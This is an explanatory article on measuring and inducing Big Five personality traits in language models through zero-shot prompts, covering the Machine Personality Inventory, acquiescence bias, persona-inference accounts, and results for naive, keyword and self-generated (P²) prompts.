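# Controlling a language model's personality with zero-shot prompts

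## Personality traits, prompts and how a model's traits are scored

A language model is a computer program that writes text in a recognisable manner, which may be warm or curt, orderly or scattered, calm or anxious. Anyone who can edit the model's input can change that manner by describing the kind of person the text should sound like. Even the line "You are an extraversive person." has a measurable effect, without retraining or sample dialogues. Researchers usually measure the effect by giving the model a personality questionnaire written for humans, both with and without the description. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Personality Prompting (P²), in which the model itself writes the description of the person.

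### Models, prompts and training

A language model is a large neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of such models, write this as a conditional probability:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

Here *x_t* is the next token, *x_{<t}* is the text so far, and *θ* is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers who want repeatable answers set the "temperature", which controls how random the pick is, to zero.

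Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, articles and websites, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further, changing its weights, on a much smaller set of chosen examples or on people's ratings of its output. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to carry out requests, whereas a base model just continues the text. Most public chatbots are instruction-tuned.

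A prompt is the text that a model receives as input. In the formula, prompting changes *x_{<t}* but not *θ*. Chat systems split the prompt into a system prompt, which holds the service operator's instructions for the whole conversation, and the user's messages, which come after it. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to nine models, putting the general rules for the test in the system message and each question in a user message. A personality description can go in either place.

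Zero-shot prompting means instructing a model in words, without giving it examples or changing its weights. A prompt that contained ten sample replies by an extravert would not be zero-shot. The questionnaires are usually zero-shot too, since they give the model a question and its answer options but no sample answers.

### The Big Five, applied to a machine

Mainstream personality psychology describes people by five broad traits, the Big Five. Jiang and colleagues explain them with adjectives from the psychological literature, among them:

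- Openness: artistic, curious, imaginative, original
- Conscientiousness: efficient, organized, reliable, thorough
- Extraversion: assertive, energetic, outgoing, talkative
- Agreeableness: forgiving, generous, kind, sympathetic
- Neuroticism: anxious, tense, touchy, worrying

Each trait is a continuum. Someone low in extraversion is an introvert, and some questionnaires turn neuroticism round and score it as emotional stability.

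Jiang and colleagues borrow a definition of human personality as characteristic patterns of "thinking, feeling and behaving", but keep only behaviour when they apply it to machines. Ye and colleagues likewise treat a trait in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses, without claiming that the model has experiences. An "extraverted" model is one whose outputs consistently resemble those of outgoing people. Questionnaire answers are a narrow sort of output and may not match the model's other behaviour.

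### From answers to a trait score

Jiang and colleagues assembled the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI) from public-domain human tests. Its items are short statements in the second person, and it comes in two versions, one with 120 items and one with about a thousand. The short version is safer to use. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) point out in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* that it is equivalent to an established human test, the IPIP-NEO-120, while the long version has errors, including a garbled item that occurs three times. The psychologist John Johnson built the IPIP-NEO-120, which has 24 items for each trait, and described it in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014).

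Every item goes into the same template, which presents a statement, such as "You love to help others", as a description of the model and includes an instruction to choose the option that best expresses how accurate the description is. The score for each option depends on the item's key. For extraversion, agreeing with a positively keyed item such as "You feel comfortable around people" indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a negatively keyed item such as "You avoid crowds" indicates less.

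| Option | Positively keyed item | Negatively keyed item |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Very Accurate | 5 | 1 |
| (B) Moderately Accurate | 4 | 2 |
| (C) Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate | 3 | 3 |
| (D) Moderately Inaccurate | 2 | 4 |
| (E) Very Inaccurate | 1 | 5 |

The trait score is the mean over the items for that trait:

$$\text{Score}_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{\alpha \in IP_d} f\big(\text{LLM}(\alpha, \text{template})\big)$$

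In this formula, *d* is the trait, *IP_d* its pool of items, *N_d* the number of items in the pool, LLM(*α*, template) the option the model picks for item *α*, and *f* the conversion in the table above. The result lies between 1 and 5.

Jiang and colleagues report both the mean and the standard deviation (σ) of the item scores within a trait, and they interpret σ as a measure of consistency. If a model's answers express a stable trait, its scores on the 24 items should be close together once the scores on negatively keyed items are reversed.

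Four openness items show why σ matters as well as the mean. Two have positive keys ("You have a vivid imagination", "You prefer variety to routine") and two have negative keys ("You dislike changes", "You do not like poetry"). A model that answers "Very Accurate" every time has endorsed both a preference for variety and a dislike of change. It scores 5, 5, 1 and 1, so its mean is 3, the middle of the scale. Every score is 2 points from the mean, so σ is 2, the largest value the scale allows. A model that always answers "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" also has a mean of 3, but its σ is 0. Neither model has shown openness or a lack of it. Jiang and colleagues therefore call a personality evident only when the mean is well away from 3 and σ is low.

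The example is a real case. BART, an early model that Jiang and colleagues used to classify each statement under one of the five options, scored 3.00 on openness with a σ of 2.00. If a share *p* of a trait's items has positive keys, a respondent who always answers "Very Accurate" gets a mean of 1 + 4*p* and a σ of 4√(*p*(1 − *p*)). These formulas match BART's scores to the second decimal for all five traits. For extraversion, Johnson gives a positive share of 75%, which yields BART's mean of 4.00 and σ of 1.73. BART's high extraversion score therefore results from the questionnaire having 18 positive extraversion items and 6 negative ones.

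Johnson left the keys unbalanced on purpose, because he put the reliability of the scales first and had seen little convincing evidence that habitual yes-saying distorts personality tests. That choice was defensible for people, but *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) found that it is a weakness for language models. The researchers gave a related 300-item test to 56 instruction-tuned models, and five of them each gave the same answer to every item. A tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, regardless of an item's content, accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between the 56 models, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude versions, showed this tendency less than the open models but still more than the average human.

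Their statistical model also shows where the damage falls. Let *θ* now stand for a respondent's true trait level and *b* for the lean toward "accurate". Positively keyed items then average *θ* + *b*, negatively keyed ones *θ* − *b* after reversal, and the trait score comes out at

$$\text{Score} = \theta + (2p - 1)\,b$$

A model's tendency to agree with items cancels out on openness, which has equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items. Half of it is added to the extraversion score, and about two fifths to the neuroticism score. It lowers the agreeableness score by a similar amount, because only 29% of those items are positively keyed. So a prompt that only made a model more inclined to agree would look like one that made it more extraverted. Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state, so their percentages do not measure how much of a prompt's effect on a single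 model comes from this tendency. Averaging the positively and negatively keyed items separately would measure this, and is easy to do.

### Neutral baselines

A neutral baseline is a model's score on the test without any personality prompt. Most early work on inducing traits starts from the baseline of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), an OpenAI model that is now obsolete. The table compares this baseline with BART's and the human average on the 120-item MPI, with σ in brackets.

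| Trait | Positive items (of 24) | BART | GPT-3.5 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 12 | 3.00 (2.00) | 3.50 (1.76) | 3.44 (1.06) |
| Conscientiousness | 11 | 2.83 (1.99) | 3.83 (1.52) | 3.60 (0.99) |
| Extraversion | 18 | 4.00 (1.73) | 4.00 (1.53) | 3.41 (1.03) |
| Agreeableness | 7 | 2.17 (1.82) | 3.58 (1.22) | 3.66 (1.02) |
| Neuroticism | 17 | 3.83 (1.82) | 3.12 (1.69) | 2.80 (1.03) |

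The human figures come from 619,150 people who filled in Johnson's questionnaire online. Jiang and colleagues computed a mean and a σ for each person and then averaged them, so the human σ measures how much one person's answers vary on average, not how much people differ from each other. Johnson had already removed respondents who seemed inattentive or whose answers were too inconsistent, so the human standard is a little stricter than one based on the general public would be.

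GPT-3.5's means are close to the human ones, except on extraversion. Its answers are less consistent than people's, although Jiang and colleagues call its consistency human-level. In their own results, σ ranges from 1.22 to 1.76 for GPT-3.5 and stays near 1.0 for people. GPT-3.5 is no more consistent on the thousand-item version, where its σ ranges from 1.40 to 1.73. Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, does reach human-level consistency, with σ between 0.87 and 1.08. GPT-NeoX 20B had a lower σ than GPT-3.5 on three of the five traits, even though it belongs to the group of base models that Jiang and colleagues describe as lacking stable personalities.

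The most informative score is openness, where GPT-3.5 had a mean of 3.50 and a σ of 1.76. At that mean, σ cannot exceed 1.94 on this scale, so most of the model's answers must have been at the two ends. Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 explain its choices, and the explanations fitted the items. This is decent evidence that the model processed the statements, but its answers still varied widely. The limit on σ also affects induced scores. At a mean of 4.9, σ can be at most 0.62, so any prompt that pushes a score close to 5 will make the model look more consistent because of the arithmetic alone.

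Newer models have a different default personality. In April 2026 Shao and colleagues gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and six other models, and compared the results with those of 603,322 people. The models generally scored above the human average on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (the questionnaire's counterpart of openness), and they varied less than people do. The two distributions largely overlapped only on extraversion. On the sixteen-trait test in *SAC* (2025), every model scored at least 4.5 out of 5 on warmth and emotional stability and 2 or less on anxiety. Ye and colleagues attribute this shared profile to fine-tuning that favours safe and helpful replies.

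A model that scores 4.5 before prompting can gain only half a point, so a small rise may reflect the limit of the scale more than a weak prompt. The baseline may also rest on fewer answers than the test has items. Shao and colleagues allowed "N/A" where a statement had no sensible meaning for an AI, and even after as many as five attempts the models gave no usable answer to about 18% of the Big Five items and a quarter of those on extraversion. The trait score is then the mean of the remaining answers. The MPI has no "N/A" option, so a model has to rate even a statement about loving large parties. Scores also shift with the wording of the test, which is another reason to compare a prompted model only with itself under the same template.

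### Many personalities behind one default

GPT-3.5 scored near the human average, even though it learned from web text by many people with different personalities. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that the model might hold many personalities but show only an average one, in which case the right prompt might bring out a particular personality and change the scores.

Later work supports the first half of this idea. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the mechanism that several researchers have proposed. A speaker's traits, values and style persist across everything that speaker writes, so a model that infers them predicts the text better, and pre-training rewards better prediction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect inside three open models. They wrote system prompts for 275 characters, from editor and jester to ghost, and recorded the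 models' internal activations while the models answered questions in each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the characters. For the one model whose base version they could also examine, the main dimensions were nearly the same before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that the range of characters comes from pre-training.

A model's default personality is a particular character that fine-tuning has taught, rather than an average one, and a personality prompt has to pull the model away from it. In the same experiments, the models' ordinary "Assistant" character lay at the edge of the most important dimension, which runs from bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other. It was closer to the middle only on less important dimensions. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model to the Assistant's region but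 only weakly keeps it there.

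## Trait names and keyword prompts

The shortest prompt that can change a model's default personality is a sentence that names a trait. Jiang and colleagues call this a naive prompt. Their template is "You are a/an X person", where X is "open", "conscientious", "extraversive", "agreeable" or "neurotic". The sentence comes before the questionnaire item, and the rest of the test stays the same.

A naive prompt depends entirely on one word, and the names of the Big Five are awkward choices because they are technical terms in psychology. In ordinary English, "open" may just mean "frank", "neurotic" is often an insult, and hardly anyone writes "extraversive". A keyword prompt depends less on any one word because it lists several everyday adjectives for the same trait. Jiang and colleagues' example for extraversion begins "You are talkative, outgoing, energetic, enthusiastic, boisterous, social".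 They take such adjectives from psychological studies and use antonyms to lower a trait.

### The lexical hypothesis

The theory behind describing personality with adjectives is the lexical hypothesis, the idea that communities eventually develop words for the differences between people that matter to them, and that more important differences are more likely to have a word of their own. If that is right, a dictionary contains a rough inventory of human traits.

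In 1884 Francis Galton estimated that English had at least a thousand words for character. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through the roughly 400,000 words in Webster's dictionary and found 17,953 terms for personality or behaviour, 4,504 of which they classed as names of stable traits. Later researchers applied factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to describe the same people. Warren Norman's 1963 analysis produced five groups, and further work on such word lists led to the Big Five. Someone writing a keyword prompt works in reverse, starting with one of the five factors and choosing a handful of adjectives that belong to it.

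The same reasoning applies fairly well to language models. They learn from text, which has many passages where, for example, an outgoing character throws a party. A model should therefore learn statistical links between an adjective and many of the behaviours that questionnaires cover.

Critics of the hypothesis object that laypeople use trait words ambiguously, and that some traits are too complex for a single word and may need a whole text. Specialists also disagree about the words. When three other reviewers sorted Allport and Odbert's terms into the same four categories, their agreement averaged about 47%.

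Testing keyword prompts with questionnaires is also somewhat circular. The adjectives and the questionnaire items come from the same research tradition and overlap in meaning, so "You are outgoing" is close to a paraphrase of "You feel comfortable around people". A high score after such a prompt shows that the model connects the two statements, but not that its other output has changed.

### Searching for words automatically

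The adjectives that psychologists find typical of a trait may not be the ones that most affect a model's scores. Automatic prompt search instead tests candidate words on the model and keeps those that produce the highest scores. Jiang and colleagues used such a search as a second baseline for P². They searched for the three most effective words for each trait, taking the candidates from a 2016 study by Kwantes and colleagues on assessing personality from people's writing.

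To save time, they scored the candidates with a 15-item questionnaire instead of the 120-item MPI, and ran it on GPT-Neo 2.7B, a freely available base model about one sixty-fifth the size of GPT-3.5. They then put the selected words into the prompt for GPT-3.5.

Both shortcuts make the search less reliable. With fifteen items, each trait has only three, so its total can take only 13 values, from 3 to 15, and candidate words are likely to tie. GPT-Neo was also one of the models whose answers were already inconsistent, with a σ between 1.41 and 1.58 on the MPI. Words that happen to raise its score on three items may not be the best ones for a much larger, instruction-tuned model.

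### Results on GPT-3.5

The table gives the score for each trait when the prompt aimed at that trait, with σ in brackets.

| Trait | Neutral baseline | Naive prompt | Searched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 (1.76) | 4.12 (1.13) | 4.08 (1.00) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 (1.52) | 4.96 (0.20) | 5.00 (0.00) |
| Extraversion | 4.00 (1.53) | 4.58 (1.15) | 4.54 (1.00) |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 (1.22) | 4.46 (0.87) | 4.50 (0.87) |
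| Neuroticism | 3.12 (1.69) | 2.83 (1.62) | 2.75 (1.59) |

Searching for prompt words gave almost no improvement over the naive prompt. Each trait has 24 items, so moving one answer by one step changes the mean by 1/24, or about 0.04. The two methods differ by that amount on four of the traits, with each ahead on two, and by twice that amount on neuroticism.

The gains over the baseline are much larger, and for at least two traits, a tendency to agree with every item cannot explain them. To score 5.00 on conscientiousness, GPT-3.5 had to choose "Very Accurate" for all 11 positively keyed items and "Very Inaccurate" for all 13 negatively keyed ones. On openness, the effects of agreeing with every item cancel out. The evidence is weakest for extraversion, which has the smallest gain and mostly positively keyed items.

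A single word raised the conscientiousness score almost to the top of the scale, so a more elaborate prompt could hardly score higher even if it worked better.

Jiang and colleagues tested the naive prompt, the searched words and the description that the model writes in the last step of P², but did not test P²'s own keyword prompt. The searched words are a poor substitute, because there are only three of them and a different model selected them. Any advantage of P² over the naive prompt could therefore come from the psychologists' adjectives, from the description the model writes from them, or from both.

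### The neurotic prompt that lowered neuroticism

Telling GPT-3.5 that it was a neurotic person reduced its neuroticism score from 3.12 to 2.83, and using the searched words instead reduced it to 2.75. Jiang and colleagues' full results, which list scores on all five traits for every prompt, suggest possible reasons.

All five naive prompts lowered neuroticism, even the one that named it. The other four brought it down to between 1.42 and 1.67. All five also raised conscientiousness and agreeableness. "You are an open person" raised conscientiousness by 0.96, more than the 0.62 it added to openness. Changes in a trait that the prompt did not target are called off-target changes. It looks as though any prompt of this kind moved GPT-3.5 toward a calm, kind and diligent character, and the word "neurotic" only partly offset this. The neurotic prompt gave a neuroticism score about 1.3 points higher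 than the 1.55 average for the other four.

That comparison probably overstates the prompt's effect. "Agreeable" and "conscientious" are compliments, and readers would expect a person described that way to be calmer than average, so the four prompts may themselves have lowered neuroticism. A prompt such as "You are a person", which Jiang and colleagues did not include, would help separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of the adjective.

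Part of the fall in neuroticism may also come from the questionnaire, because most of its neuroticism items are positively keyed. By the formula of Meyer and colleagues, a drop of 0.7 points in the model's tendency to answer "accurate" would produce the whole fall of 0.29. The same drop would raise agreeableness and lower extraversion, and under the neurotic prompt agreeableness rose by 0.50 and extraversion fell by 1.08. But it would hardly affect conscientiousness, which has nearly equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items. Conscientiousness rose by 0.46, so less agreement is at best part of the explanation.

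The word "neurotic" did affect GPT-3.5's answers. The neurotic prompt was the only one of the five that took extraversion below 3, which fits an anxious, withdrawn person. Its σ of 1.62 on neuroticism means that the model still rated some signs of neuroticism very high and others very low.

The trait that moves the wrong way can differ between models, so a one-line prompt that works on one model can backfire on another. The first draft of the paper, which called P² Chain Prompting, reports results for the older GPT-3. Neuroticism rose as intended, from 2.12 to 2.42 with the naive prompt and to 2.83 with the searched words. But conscientiousness fell from 4.38 to 4.08 with the naive prompt and to 4.25 with the searched words, when it should have risen.

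### Prompting as inference about the speaker

A list of six adjectives mentions neither parties nor crowds, yet it changes a model's answers about both. One explanation starts from the idea that a model learns in pre-training to continue text by many kinds of speaker, or personas. A prompt is then evidence about who is speaking. In the notation of probability,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{z} P(\text{answer} \mid z)\; P(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

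where *z* runs over the personas. The model's answer is an average of the answers that the personas would give, weighted by how probable each persona is in the light of the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

$$P(z \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid z)\; P(z)$$

Suppose there are only two personas, an outgoing one with a prior probability of 0.3 and a reserved one with 0.7. Suppose also that the words "talkative, outgoing, energetic" are nine times likelier to accompany the outgoing persona. The weight of the outgoing persona then rises from 0.3 to

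$$\frac{0.3 \times 9}{0.3 \times 9 + 0.7 \times 1} = \frac{2.7}{3.4} \approx 0.79$$

If the outgoing persona endorses "You love large parties" with probability 0.9 and the reserved one with probability 0.2, endorsement rises from 0.41 to about 0.76. The new weights apply to every other item as well:

| Statement | Outgoing persona | Reserved persona | Before the keywords | After the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
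| You love large parties | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| You avoid crowds | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Keywords can change a behaviour without mentioning it, because they change the weights on the personas, and each persona has its own rate of that behaviour. The example also shows why adding more keywords soon stops helping. A second set of words, again nine times as likely with the outgoing persona and independent of the first, would raise that persona's weight to 0.97 and endorsement to 0.88. More words could not raise endorsement above 0.90, the rate of the most outgoing persona available. Real adjectives for one trait are near-synonyms, so they add even less than independent evidence would.

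The mathematics comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, in which Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) asked why models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in a prompt. They assumed that each training document has a hidden topic, or "concept", that a model must infer to continue the document coherently. They proved that a model trained on a mixture of simple text generators (hidden Markov models) can infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt, even though prompts do not look like training documents. Neural networks they trained on a small artificial dataset of this kind also learned from examples in the prompt. Zero-shot personality prompts contain no examples, so applying the theory to them extends it beyond the proof.

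Others have since replaced topics with speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* credits the persona hypothesis to, among others, the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022 and Marks, Lindsey and Olah in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives the clearest argument for the formula itself. Human text is a mixture of the output of many authors, and pre-training brings the model's distribution closer to that of the text. With representative data and complete training, the model's distribution would become the same mixture. This claim applies only to base models in that ideal limit.

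### Early evidence from BERT and GPT-2

If the account applies best to base models, the experiments in *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models* (Caron and Srivastava, 2023) might support it, because they used BERT and the smallest GPT-2, neither of which had any instruction tuning. These models belong to an earlier generation, although the paper's first draft, *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022), came out some months after the first draft of P².

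The researchers rewrote a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as sentences with a gap, such as "I am {blank} the life of the party", and offered five adverbs from "never" (1 point) to "always" (5 points). BERT is trained to fill gaps, so they took its most probable adverb. For GPT-2, they compared the probabilities of the five completed sentences.

To change the score, Caron and Srivastava put a completed item in front of the test, for example "I am always the life of the party". They combined ten items with five adverbs each to make 50 contexts per trait. They rated the change they expected from each context on a scale from −2 to 2, then compared these ratings with the changes they observed. For each item, they calculated the correlation across its five adverbs, and the median was 0.84 for BERT and 0.81 for GPT-2.

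These medians overstate how consistently the contexts controlled the scores. The means were only 0.40 and 0.54, because some contexts moved the score in the wrong direction. Double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself" may have been one reason. Each correlation is also based on only five data points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. However, the pattern across all the contexts was significant for both models.

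A bigger worry is that a model could gain points by copying the adverb it had just received, because the test included the same item that served as context. When the researchers replaced the answer to that item with the model's unprompted answer, the mean correlations fell to 0.25 for BERT and 0.40 for GPT-2. The adjustment also removes some legitimate variation, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret. But the remaining correlations reflect the effect of one statement on the answers to other statements, which the account predicts and copying does not.

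In a test closer to inference about a speaker, Caron and Srivastava had 404 people complete the questionnaire and describe their own personality in a paragraph. They then gave each paragraph to the models as context and compared the models' scores with the writer's. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the model and on how the researchers filtered the data. So even these small models got some information about the writer's traits from free text, although far from all of it.

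The effect also appeared in generated text. GPT-2 continued sentences such as "I am always the life of the party. When I talk to others, I", and the researchers used each continuation as the context for another questionnaire. The resulting scores correlated at 0.49 with those from the original context. The researchers measured the text's personality with a questionnaire answered by a language model, without human raters.

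Across all the contexts, BERT's scores covered nearly the whole human range on emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, but high agreeableness was hard to reach. GPT-3.5 was easy to make agreeable but hard to make neurotic. Fine-tuning for pleasant and helpful replies may explain the difference by changing which personalities are easy to produce, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence for this.

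### Newer tests and difficulties

Later work confirms that models express assigned personas. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) collected 145,090 posts and comments by simulated users and trained a classifier to identify the persona behind a text. Among the 43 personas with enough text, the classifier was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. On text from a single model, accuracy was 50.8% for Gemma, 42.7% for Magistral and lowest for Qwen, so models evidently differ in how far they adopt a persona. But the classifier could also succeed if a model only repeated topics and phrases from its persona description, so these results do not show whether models express personas by inference or by copying.

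A more serious difficulty is that GPT-3.5's neuroticism score fell when the prompt said "You are a neurotic person." If the word "neurotic" is more likely to accompany neurotic personas, Bayes' rule can only increase their weight, and the score should rise. Fine-tuning that favours the Assistant could explain a small rise, but not a fall. Even if it left the neurotic personas a prior weight of just 1%, words nine times more likely with them would raise that weight to about 8%. The account therefore needs a further assumption, either that something else changed as well, such as the model's tendency to agree, or that the bare questionnaire and the prompt evoke different sets of personas. Either may be true, but neither follows from Bayes' rule.

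*R²A* (2026) describes another way a prompt can fall short. It separates persona selection, which determines the character that applies, from persona realisation, which turns that character into behaviour in a given task. A model might put most of the weight on an outgoing persona but still portray outgoing people badly, so a low questionnaire score cannot show whether selection or realisation failed.

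The account's flexibility is also a weakness. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) allows almost any hidden information that helps a model to count as a "concept", and lists as open problems how models acquire concepts in pre-training and how a prompt locates the right one. Without independent answers to these questions, one can easily invent a persona that fits whatever a model has just done. For now, the formula is best treated as a hypothesis that explains why the effects of keywords spread but poorly predicts their size or, for neuroticism, even their direction.

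Experiments on simulated populations also suggest that models are poor at this kind of inference when there is little evidence. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) had models expand bare demographic statistics into detailed personas and compared the resulting personality distributions with human data. It described the models' use of Bayesian reasoning as "markedly underdeveloped", though this task is much harder than inferring traits from a finished profile. The results were much closer to the human data when the prompt had the model build a persona through narrative than when it gave direct instructions.

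## Self-generated descriptions and the chain of prompts

Personality Prompting (P²) has the model expand a list of adjectives into a short description of a person, which then serves as the prompt. Jiang and colleagues expected this to work better than a hand-written instruction because they thought that several short sentences would influence a model more than one, and that text drawn from the model's own knowledge of a trait would be "more suited for the model".

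### The algorithm

P² takes a trait and a target model as inputs and produces text that can be put before any question.

1. Write a naive prompt that names the trait.
2. Turn it into a keyword prompt, with antonyms if the aim is to lower the trait.
3. Give the keyword prompt to the target model and have it write a few sentences about a person with these traits. The reply is the self-generated description.
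4. Put the description before each test question and record the answer.

Jiang and colleagues count the first three as the method, and the fourth is its use. In symbols,

$$s = M(k_d), \qquad a_i = M(s, q_i)$$

where *M* is the model, *k_d* the keyword prompt for trait *d*, *s* the description, *q_i* the *i*-th question and *a_i* the answer to it. The description has no index *i*, because the model writes it once and the same text precedes all 120 items of the MPI. The extra cost is therefore one short piece of writing per trait, plus a longer prompt for every question.

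The final prompt has three parts: the description, the context of the question and the question itself. On the MPI, the description comes before the usual template. For essays, Jiang and colleagues put the description on a line labelled "Context" and a scenario on a line labelled "Premise". In the scenario for extraversion, a guest arrives at a party full of strangers and finds that the friend who invited them is late. In the last line of the prompt, they asked the model to describe how it would feel and what it would do.

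### Extraversion, step by step

For extraversion, GPT-3.5 wrote the portrait from the keyword prompt that begins "You are talkative, outgoing, energetic". The code that Jiang and colleagues released includes both the finished prompts and functions for generating new ones.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, followed the same procedure, except that GPT-4 wrote the portraits for all the models they tested. They printed every stage for extraversion. The naive prompt is "You are extraverted." The keyword prompt is "You are active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative." The portrait has 68 words and begins "You are an extraverted person, marked by your active lifestyle".

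The first two sentences of the portrait restate all six keywords in their original order, some as nouns ("boundless energy"). The remaining two describe typical situations and effects on other people that the keywords only imply. This person is often at the heart of conversations, attracts others, starts lively exchanges and connects easily with people.

The portrait might help with questionnaire items about situations. A model rating "You feel comfortable around people" can find nearly the same idea in the portrait, whereas with the keywords it has to infer it from "outgoing". But this overlap makes the questionnaire a more circular test of the portrait than of the keywords.

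The portrait is also flattering. It describes the person as "vibrant" and "a memorable presence", which the keywords do not imply. A model that takes on such a character might give more favourable answers in general, not just more extraverted ones.

### What P² borrows from chain-of-thought prompting

Jiang and colleagues credit the third step to chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. In an arithmetic problem, for example, the model first writes the subtotals, which become part of the text from which it predicts the final number. The original version taught models to do this with a few worked examples.

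P² borrows the idea of having the model write something useful and then continue from it, but leaves out the worked examples and the reasoning about the question. A chain of thought differs for every problem because it is an attempt to solve that problem, whereas the P² portrait is written before the model has seen any question. On the MPI, the model then picks an option straight away, without first reasoning about how an extravert would feel about large parties. The "chain" refers to the steps for building the prompt. A user could also have the model reason before each answer, but that would be a separate choice.

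The portrait depends only on the keywords and on what the model has already learned, so it is not obvious why the extra step should help. One possible explanation is that the model uses the prompt to infer who is speaking. The six adjectives fit many kinds of outgoing people, and a portrait describes one of them in more detail, so it should narrow the range and make the answers more consistent, even if it does not raise the average. But a good portrait by another model or a human writer should have the same effect, so this account gives no reason to prefer the target model's own words.

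### Scores on GPT-3.5

The table shows the MPI score for each trait when P² was used to target that trait, with σ in brackets, alongside the scores for the neutral baseline and the naive prompt.

| Trait | P² | Change from baseline | Change from naive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.54 (0.76) | +1.04 | +0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.92 (0.28) | +1.09 | −0.04 |
| Extraversion | 4.58 (0.76) | +0.58 | 0.00 |
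| Agreeableness | 5.00 (0.00) | +1.42 | +0.54 |
| Neuroticism | 3.75 (1.42) | +0.63 | +0.92 |

P² raised every trait above the baseline, including neuroticism, which both shorter prompts had lowered. It scored higher than the naive prompt only on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The naive prompt had already reached 4.96 on conscientiousness, which left little room for improvement.

Extraversion did have room to rise, but P² produced the same mean as the naive prompt. However, σ fell from 1.15 to 0.76, and with only 24 items these figures nearly determine the individual answers. Under the naive prompt, 21 items must have scored 5, one scored 3 and two scored 1, so GPT-3.5 flatly contradicted its assigned personality twice. Under P², no item can have scored 1, and at most one scored 2. The portrait removed the outright contradictions and replaced some of the top scores with milder ones,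 as we would expect if a portrait narrows the range of possible speakers.

Agreeableness is the clearest success. GPT-3.5 gave the most agreeable answer to all 24 items, which it could not have done by agreeing with every item.

Such a tendency cannot explain the result for neuroticism either. By the formula of Meyer and colleagues, GPT-3.5's lean toward "accurate" would have had to grow by about 2.2 points to produce the whole difference of 0.92 between P² and the naive prompt. The same change would have lowered agreeableness by 0.92, but agreeableness was only 0.16 lower. Still, neuroticism remained the weakest of the five traits, and the model's answers on that trait were far from consistent (σ = 1.42).

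The method worked less well on a smaller model, Alpaca 7B. P² raised the target traits by 0.21 to 0.79 points, but σ increased for all five, more than doubling for neuroticism, from 0.88 to 1.85. The portraits therefore made Alpaca's answers less consistent, whereas they generally made GPT-3.5's more consistent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not capture the essence of a personality.

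### Does the model's own wording matter?

Jiang and colleagues made only one portrait per trait and did not search for better ones, to avoid picking favourable results. They then had GPT-4 reword each portrait five times and tested the new versions on GPT-3.5.

| Trait | Original portrait | Range of five paraphrases | Mean of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.54 | 3.67–4.25 | 4.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.92 | 4.83–4.96 | 4.87 |
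| Extraversion | 4.58 | 4.17–4.54 | 4.34 |
| Agreeableness | 5.00 | 4.58–4.75 | 4.68 |
| Neuroticism | 3.75 | 3.92–4.50 | 4.22 |

The portrait's advantage on openness disappeared when it was reworded. The paraphrases averaged 4.07, about the same as the 4.12 that GPT-3.5 reached with the naive prompt, "You are an open person". They also differed from each other by up to 0.58 points, more than the original portrait's lead of 0.42 over the naive prompt. One portrait per trait is therefore too few to show that portraits in general are better for openness. Compared with the naive prompt, the paraphrases did worse on extraversion, kept a smaller advantage on agreeableness, and had a larger advantage on neuroticism than the original portrait did.

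These results seem to support the claim that a model responds best to its own words. The original portrait scored highest of the six versions on openness, extraversion and agreeableness. If all six versions were equally good, the original would have a one-in-six chance of scoring highest on any one trait, and only about a 4% chance of doing so on three or more of the five traits.

But all of GPT-4's versions beat the original on neuroticism, the trait on which GPT-3.5 most needed a better prompt. Perhaps GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful and pleasant, wrote too mild a description of an anxious person. If so, a model's own knowledge is least useful for the traits that its training discourages. The scores alone cannot confirm this because they do not show what GPT-4 changed.

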